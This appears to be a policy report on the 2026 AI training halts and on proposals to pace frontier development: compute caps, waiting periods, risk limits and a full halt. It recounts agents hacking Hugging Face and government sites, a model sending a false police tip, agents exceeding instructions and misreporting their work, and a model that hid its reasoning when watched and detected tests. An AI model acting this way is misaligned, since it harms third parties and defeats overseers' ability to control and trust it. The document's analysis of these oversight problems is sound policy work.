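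Neither company stopped everything. Both mainly halted work that gave capable models tools or a way to reach other people's computers. Anthropic later decided to delay pretraining, but said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. Incidents continued at both companies after the summer's halts. In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia.

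### Did the halts delay releases or lower scores?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, according to its list of releases. Both dates fall within the September pause. The company described GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. Companies finish training models well before they launch them, so an 11-day halt needn't affect that month's launches.

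The clearest delay was to OpenAI's best model. Customers who would have got GPT-6.1 Astra sometime in October waited until November 17 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a delay of 17 to 47 days. The August pause may also have delayed GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI never published an earlier release date to compare with.

The pauses would be almost impossible to detect in capability scores. The August pause of RL training and the September pause total about 25 days. At the usual rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI would have lost only about one point even if it had made no progress on those days. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which put OpenAI's progress since GPT-5 at about 16 points a year.

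GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on the Agents' Last Exam test at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The pauses may still have had an effect, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have built without them.

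The new safeguards may eventually delay OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Suppose a lab's total compute triples every year and monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed for all of its work. Monitoring would then put the lab about two months behind, more than twice the length of the two pauses combined. The actual delay should be shorter, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its computing this way. Investigating the Hugging Face hack probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute, according to experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is little for a company that was seeking investment in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

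Around the start of December, OpenAI called for shared limits on AI capabilities. It said that the September pause had also hurt its competitive position and that it couldn't tell whether other labs held themselves to comparable standards, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. That is plausible, though a company asking for rules that would bind its rivals has a reason to emphasize how much the pause hurt it.

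### Inquiries and lawsuits

In early September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began investigating OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). A senator can embarrass a company and, with a committee's support, subpoena it, but can't order it to stop training.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more power. On September 30 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began during the summer, and Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) says it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If so, the disclosure can't have caused the inquiry, though it surely gave the agency more to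 investigate.

In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and statements about privacy, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials could show whether the companies deceived customers. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that an FTC investigation can end in civil penalties. When the agency confirmed the inquiry, it had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

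A deception case could simply lead companies to promise less. But the FTC has often settled data security cases with orders that last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. A similar order could impose lasting conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, without a new law from Congress.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, claiming that it had violated consumer protection laws. California sued in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations.

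Some of the incidents involved governments. OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had unexpectedly interacted with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, though it said they had accessed only public information. An experimental model also accessed an Australian health system database. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so more complaints seem likely.

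### Technical failure, prudence or politics

The incidents were technical failures, since the agents did things that OpenAI didn't want and its security failed to contain them. But the halts were not a technical limit, because OpenAI's methods were still working. The agents were dangerous partly because they had become so good at hacking. Much of the repair work was ordinary computer security, such as patching software and correcting settings.

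GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. If persistence and obedience conflict, companies might reach a point where each more capable agent is too unreliable to sell. That would be a technical limit on useful AI even if test scores kept rising. OpenAI released a successor seven weeks after withholding the model, which suggests that the company hasn't reached that point, unless it lowered its standards. The worry is still reasonable because OpenAI reports that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

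The best evidence for prudence is a less famous episode. In July OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, staff noticed unwanted behavior that their tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. The behavior had no known victim and caused no public outcry, so politics can't easily explain that pause. In September OpenAI described the August pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough.

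Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may have protected OpenAI's sales as well as the public, because businesses don't want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

OpenAI has been less open to outside checks on its work. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The program OpenAI announced in November gives four organizations access to some of its models, data and staff. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. METR's part of the program includes OpenAI's largest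 RL run, so the next decision to pause or restart may get more outside scrutiny.

Whether these halts count as political limits depends on how much weight one gives to public pressure. Nobody in government is known to have ordered or requested any of them. The July and August halts came before Hawley's probe and the FTC's confirmation of its inquiry. By late September the pressure was much greater. Altman had publicly agreed that AI development needed pacing, and OpenAI was about to sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Its announcement that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before both the signing and its own developer conference. ITPro says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced its decision on outside evaluators, but that overstates OpenAI's remark that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord.

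Prudence best explains the halts, especially the early ones, though OpenAI's fear of what officials and the public might do next probably made the later ones easier to justify. The halts were weak political limits because OpenAI could end each one when it chose, and it released a more capable Astra while the FTC was still investigating. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while the two companies were competing hard for business customers.

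## The employees' letter and four ways for the US government to slow the frontier

If one AI company halts its research, its rivals carry on. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help with this problem.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. Five days later the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab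 Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). An employee could therefore sign without believing that AI was already moving too fast, which probably helped attract so many signatures.

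The employees wanted the government involved because of what they called "intense competitive pressure". *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that in 2025 OpenAI left itself room to loosen its safety rules if a rival put out a high-risk model with weaker protections. A private deal between companies to slow down would also be legally risky. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a deal, warns that it could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output, which can violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Government involvement, or an exemption from Congress, would reduce that risk.

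The letter left most of the policy open, including how capable AI should be before anyone slows it down, how much to slow it, and who decides. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the think tank IFP find three implicit claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and building the option to slow down is a good response. They see good evidence of progress toward automation but are less sure how dangerous it would be.

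In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure where the frontier is, though he still prefers the word "pacing" to "pause". Dossier's hostile reply, *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, asks who would sit on the committee that sets the pace, and suggests it would be the signatories. That worry is fair, because most people who understand frontier training work for the companies doing it.

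### A temporary pause

Eight days later, the AI Futures Project, a research group under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to work out the policy details. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed four ways for the government to slow American companies. They had spent most of a week on the ideas and called them tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. Auditors would treat any other large use of the chips as a violation. The ban would be much broader than OpenAI's halts in 2026, which let some training continue.

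A company could evade the pause by training on chips the auditors don't know about. It could also save its customers' conversations to train on later, and its researchers could keep thinking about better methods. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang" if a government delays only training runs. Companies would keep finding better methods during the delay, then use them all at once when training resumed, unless the methods were stolen first. Banning experiments as well would prevent much of the overhang.

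But a rule that sends all compute to customers would also stop safety research that needs compute. That is a major drawback if the purpose of slowing down is to make AI safer, and a good reason to keep such a pause short. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. They would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

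### Minimum shares of compute

Companies could resume training if they reserved minimum shares of their compute for certain uses. Lifland and colleagues suggest, for example, at least 70% for external inference and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave a company at most 5% for unpublished research, including most of the work on its next model.

Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the shares. They would check that the company had published all the code and outputs from the 25 units, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't have to decide which projects count as safety research, a question researchers themselves argue about. A company could use the 25 units to make its models more capable, but its rivals would get the results for free.

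No leading lab publishes a verified account of how it uses its compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating this use from outside the labs. An older Epoch estimate put OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute at about $7 billion, of which about $5 billion went to research and training. In November 2026, two of the August post's authors published a sample lab disclosure on the website for *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Its numbers are illustrative but consistent with Epoch's estimate for OpenAI.

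| Use of 100 units of compute | Example lab without limits | Same lab, slowed down | August minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 | at least 70 |
| Making models more capable | 66 | 20 | at most 5, if unpublished |
| Other research | 4 | 11 | at least 25, published |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 | – |
| Idle | 7 | 7 | – |

The August minimums would cut the example lab's capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 5%, a 13-fold reduction. If the lab's total compute triples every year, that 5% would match the original 66% in about two years and four months. The delay in capabilities could be longer or shorter, because research also depends on ideas and on how much AI speeds it up. A fixed percentage also allows more research every year as a company buys more chips. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to track capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch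 Capabilities Index and some private tests, and to adjust the minimums.

Their newer proposal is looser. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (when AI that improves AI makes capabilities rise extremely fast) by a year. Cutting 66 units to 15 would put a lab about 16 months behind by the same simple arithmetic, so their estimate is at least plausible.

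Under the newer proposal, a company records every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how many hours. It converts hours on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

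A company could cheat in many ways, such as by labeling capabilities research as something else, training on the answers it gives customers, or running experiments on somebody else's computers. It could label some research misleadingly without lying outright, since plenty of research makes a model both safer and more capable. Some customers' contracts also forbid the company to keep their conversations, so the auditor can't read those conversations to check that they are real.

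Outside computers are an especially difficult problem for auditors because AI companies rent so much of their compute. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed for its share sale in October but by early November had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue also comes through those companies' cloud marketplaces. An auditor who saw only Anthropic's own records could miss a lot.

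Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company allowed to use 5% for unpublished research could secretly use 11%. The same error would matter much less under a 15% cap, so the looser limit might be easier to enforce.

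Customers might benefit from the minimums. The example lab would have to go from 19 units of external inference to 70, and it would probably need to cut prices or give customers more computing per answer to find that much demand. Investors would lose some of the future models they had paid for. Safety research would get about six times as much compute, perhaps more than the field has good ideas for. The government would also have to decide how to count idle chips, because a lab with 7 of its 100 units always idle can't commit 95 units to any set of uses.

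### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

Lifland and colleagues propose that the government choose between the compute minimums and a limit on which models can automate AI research. Their best guess is that companies should automate research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, so a model that finished in January could start helping to build its successors in October. Anthropic later proposed a wait of only 60 to 90 days before AI builds its successor.

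A nine-month delay would give people time to notice if a model is deceptive before it can sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals. It would also slow the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. If AI improves at its usual rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a lab's researchers would be working with models about 10 points weaker than its best. If progress doubled in speed, the gap would grow to 21 points, so the same rule would restrict labs more as AI sped up.

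The effect on the overall pace is harder to predict. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, which suggests that taking away the newest models could slow the lab a lot. But nine-month-old models can also write code and run experiments, so the lab would keep some of the benefit.

Auditors would need to know when each model finished training and which models a company's researchers and agents were using. Checking this requires most of the same records as the compute minimums. Lifland notes that a company could have the restricted model do research as if for a customer, then use the results internally. Or it could buy access to a rival's newest model. Auditors would have to distinguish real customers from disguised research and make sure they had accounted for all the company's chips.

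A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post noted that it's difficult to say when training ends, because companies keep adjusting their models. If every update restarted the nine-month wait, a lab that fixed a security flaw in its research model couldn't use the model for another nine months. If updates didn't count, the lab could keep making an old model more capable and call the changes maintenance. The reader also worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment, the degree to which models do what people intend.

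The rule would also be commercially odd, because a lab could sell its newest model to banks and hospitals while its own researchers had to use last year's.

### A maximum level of risk

Lifland and colleagues would ideally set a maximum level of risk, for which compute shares and waiting periods are only rough substitutes. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. For example, they suggest that a company might have to keep its existential risk, roughly the chance of human extinction or something equally permanent, below 1% a month.

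This would reward companies for being safe instead of merely slow. A company with strong evidence that its next model was safe could train it. Companies would also have a reason to agree on a method that was safer but ten times less efficient, because it would lower all their scores. They could then safely build more capable models, which would help with safety research.

The example's figure of 1% a month is alarmingly high, though, because it gives a company an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If five companies each run that risk independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe that year is 45%. To keep their combined risk near 1% a year, each would have to stay below about 0.017% a month. Nobody can estimate the risk from a new kind of AI that precisely, and two honest assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten.

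A company could exploit that uncertainty by hiring lenient assessors or by showing them only favorable evidence. The models may also mislead assessors. According to Rodriguez, researchers testing GPT-6 Astra found that about half the time, it could tell it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. They reported that they could not judge the model's safety, but OpenAI released it anyway. If the government set a maximum risk level, it would have to decide whether to allow a model's release when assessors can't tell if the model exceeds that level.

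Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that judgments of risk are subjective, which makes the risk limit more vulnerable than the other options to a malicious or incompetent government. An administration could pressure assessors to pass a friendly company and fail one it disliked. A rule that counts chip-hours would be harder to abuse this way. The risk limit would also take the longest to prepare, because the assessors it needs mostly don't exist yet.

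### When to start, and with what authority

In August, Lifland and colleagues said the US government could require companies to slow down with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. On November 10, Lifland argued more urgently that companies should start pacing as soon as possible. The same day, the AI Futures Project published a forecast that the intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027.

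Lifland would start with verified disclosure of how companies use their compute, because nearly every restriction short of switching off the chips depends on it. Companies could begin disclosing this before any law required them to. A lab that slowed down could then prove it to its rivals, and legislators would have a working system to copy. Lifland and colleagues also want the government to build its own means of measuring frontier capabilities.

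In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP propose that the government define in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Only if companies reach that point would the government slow them down, by pushing them to move resources toward safety work and serving customers. The group isn't certain that slowing development would do more good than harm, so it favors steps that would be worth taking even if the danger proves small. It also fears that without preparation, a public backlash could produce cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

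The choice between these positions depends on how much warning one expects. A threshold avoids slowing useful AI for no reason, but somebody has to notice when AI crosses it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks and still left the size of the speed-up uncertain. If capabilities can jump within a few months, a slowdown that has to wait that long for confirmation might come too late.

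Readers objected in most detail to the claim that the government could act at once. One pointed out that no federal statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on capability. A president would probably have to stretch an emergency law such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that this act doesn't authorize tariffs, so the Court might not let it be used to limit AI training either. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct materials and facilities for national defense, but it exists mainly to make companies produce more. The reader thought a new statute and the rules under it would take four to six years.

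Another reader replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the September 11 attacks and again during the pandemic. Both points seem right. Congress could write a temporary pause in a page or two after a disaster. Compute minimums need definitions, auditors and an agency to handle disputes, which take time to set up even in an emergency. So Congress would be more likely to choose the pause, the crudest of the four options, unless somebody had already drafted a better one.

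Auditors would also need a legal right to enter, as bank examiners have. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic is voluntary, as a third reader noted, so Anthropic could withdraw it just as an audit was about to restrict training.

All four options would bind only American companies. One objection is that China would then overtake them, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that such restrictions would probably shrink the American lead without eliminating it.

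### The case for a full halt

Some people think slowing down isn't enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

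The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes the most thorough argument for stopping. Its leaders hold that training rewards good behavior but doesn't let developers choose which goals a model ends up with. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could defeat any attempt to correct it, so people might not get to learn from the first failure. If nobody solves that problem, slowing down only postpones the disaster. Larsen and Dean partly agree. They think a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange something stricter.

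MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI, and then use it jointly. Its researchers have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, ban research toward superintelligence and forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, the ceiling in the 2023 letter, is thought to have taken about 20 times as many. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

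In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed enforcing the halt through hardware. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group write that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. They think a few controls would have a large effect because the supply chain is so concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of the researchers say the pause might last about ten years.

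Existing chips are the weak point of that plan. The data centers that trained GPT-6 Astra would still work after the factories switched over, and replacing their chips would take years. The researchers answer that anyone training a much better model would need to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while convincing the world that they were only serving customers. That would be hard to hide, but it would get easier if training methods improved to need less compute, and the researchers concede that the length of the pause depends on this.

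Critics of a halt stress what people would lose. Dossier asks what anyone would tell a cancer patient whose treatment depended on the next model. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using ChatGPT as they do today, and that existing models could still transform medicine. The strength of this reply depends on whether today's models are good enough to find the treatment.

It also assumes that inspectors can tell a data center that serves customers from one that trains models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could check now or in the near future. But David (in Somerville), who writes as a non-expert, thinks the tools aren't ready in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). If a treaty paused training today, he expects countries would probably have to shut down data centers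 until the tools were ready. Auditors inside a cooperative American company have an easier job than inspectors in a rival country, so ChatGPT is more likely to stay available during a domestic halt than an international one. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Washington to start preparing verification measures with China now.

The most common reply is that governments won't do it. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the AI Futures Project's plan for a temporary US-China pause to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also fairly pessimistic, though more about international restraint than domestic regulation. It adds that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

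## Anthropic's proposed waiting period before AI builds its successor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the employees' letter in July but opposes a full halt. He published three essays on AI policy in 2026 and asked for more in each one. In June he wanted the government to test frontier models roughly as it tests airplanes. In September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. On November 30 he outlined a federal law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

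### From airplane tests to a slowdown

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. In June of that year, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that stricter rules would have been premature, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and legislators could easily have targeted the wrong ones. He thought stricter rules were no longer premature, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had proved good enough at hacking to threaten banks and infrastructure, and he expected biological risks to follow.

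Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would check any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He wanted to limit that power to the four dangers and guard it against political favoritism.

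Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient evaluator.

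None of this would slow down a company whose models passed the tests. In June, Amodei thought tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He didn't want to propose them before the evidence supported them, but three months later he wanted a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that two things had changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is speculative, though it is based on an attack that did happen.

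Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter "made little sense", because researchers couldn't have done much with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

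This is a good argument about laboratory research, but governments could also have used the time to prepare. Congress could have set up a testing agency in 2023 and trained its inspectors on weak models. In June, Amodei worried that policymakers were at least a year behind the technology.

His September plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, the United States would try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls.

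Amodei still rejects a pause. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition depends on China.

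### Five principles for a federal law

The November essay sets out five principles for legislation that would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary, outlines them in detail:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would also disclose serious incidents to the public.
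2. Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test models for national security risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, who could work for the government or for a licensed private organization.
4. Companies would observe a waiting period before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
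5. An agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could train or deploy a model above a threshold only if they met matching safety and security requirements.

The biggest change since June is that the government could act before a company releases a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a law covering only releases would not have applied to the incident that did most to change Amodei's mind. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that these demands also go beyond the voluntary accord Anthropic signed at the White House in September.

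The fifth principle is Amodei's alternative to the AI Futures Project's proposed compute limits. An agency could stop a model because its safeguards lagged behind its capabilities, even if it posed no immediate danger. The agency would need a good measure of capability to do this, and Amodei credits OpenAI with a new one called perplexity, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. He would let states pass stricter safety rules in most areas. thezvi agrees on both points.

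### How the waiting period would work

Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. He thinks full recursive self-improvement may be possible soon and would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

Amodei proposes the waiting period as a middle ground between those extremes. It would start at "perhaps 60 to 90 days", according to a passage quoted by the mathematician Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. An agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time, the company couldn't use the new model to make future models more capable, though it would probably get narrow exceptions for alignment, security and other safety work.

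*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs neutrons to keep a chain reaction from running away. The waiting period would similarly give people time to study each new model before it speeds up work on the next.

How much this would slow progress depends mostly on how useful the older model is. As an illustration, suppose a lab needs 180 days to produce each generation of AI when its researchers always use the newest model. If all capabilities research stopped during a 75-day wait, each generation would take 255 days and the rate of progress would fall by 29%. But research wouldn't stop, because the lab could keep using the older model. If the newest model makes research only 20% faster than the older one, the lab loses just 12.5 days of work during the wait, and the rate falls by 6%. The same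 arithmetic gives these results for other cases:

| Length of wait | Fall in rate if research stops | Fall if the newest model doubles research speed | Fall if the newest model adds 20% to research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 60 days | 25% | 14% | 5% |
| 75 days | 29% | 17% | 6% |
| 90 days | 33% | 20% | 8% |

The last column is probably the most realistic at the current pace. Frontier models typically gain only about 3 points on the Epoch index in 75 days, so the older model would usually be slightly weaker. After an unusually large jump, the third column might be more realistic.

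The wait would matter more if AI took over most of the research and generations came faster. If research stopped for 75 days in each generation, the rate of new generations would fall by 29% if each otherwise took 180 days, and by 71% if each took 30. This is the best argument for Amodei's comparison with a control rod, because the rule would restrict companies little while progress is ordinary and most in the situation he fears.

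Like the AI Futures Project's nine-month version, the rule would need a way to handle updates. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and early November, or about one update every 11 weeks. If each update counted as "significantly" more capable, a 75-day wait would keep every version out of capabilities research until its successor was nearly ready.

Sixty to 90 days does seem long enough for a serious outside study, since METR's assessment of Anthropic fitted into about that time.

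### Anthropic's 14-day trial

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it may be lengthened.

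The exemption is sensible because new models are very useful for defense. Parekh notes that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that its own models found many of them. But the exemption is also the easiest way around the rule, since a project that makes models easier to control may also make them more capable.

Häggström is scathing about the 14-day waiting period. He supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach an AI it can no longer stop. Six waits would delay that moment by only 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during them. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do, and that Anthropic should therefore stop.

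His arithmetic is more favorable to the proposed law. Six waits of 75 days would add 450 days, or about 15 months, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. But this assumes that a lab makes no progress while it waits, which Häggström recognizes is optimistic. If the lab lost only 12.5 days each time, as in the example above, six waits would add 75 days.

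The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei defends the short trial by arguing that even a limited delay prevents a new model from going straight to work on its successor. His reason for not stopping alone is what he calls the "race to the top", in which a safety-conscious company at the frontier can raise standards elsewhere, for example when a recruit tells the companies she turned down that she chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices. Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi considers that a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

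Fourteen days is too short to affect the pace of AI much. The trial is useful mainly because Anthropic has to work out how to keep researchers and their agents off a model that is already running elsewhere in the company. Legislators would need to know whether that works before requiring it of everyone.

### The delay to the next model

Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, is a bigger sacrifice. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

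Anthropic is using the time to make its model weights harder to steal. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It is also improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments. Before it adopts a significant new training method, it checks whether the method would make a model less safe or make it harder for people to follow what the model is doing and why.

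Dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following, including senior leaders. These moves may slow the company for longer than the six weeks. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests.

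Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Epoch index usually rises 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. Anthropic probably won't lose that much, since it can keep improving its existing models while it waits to pretrain the next one.

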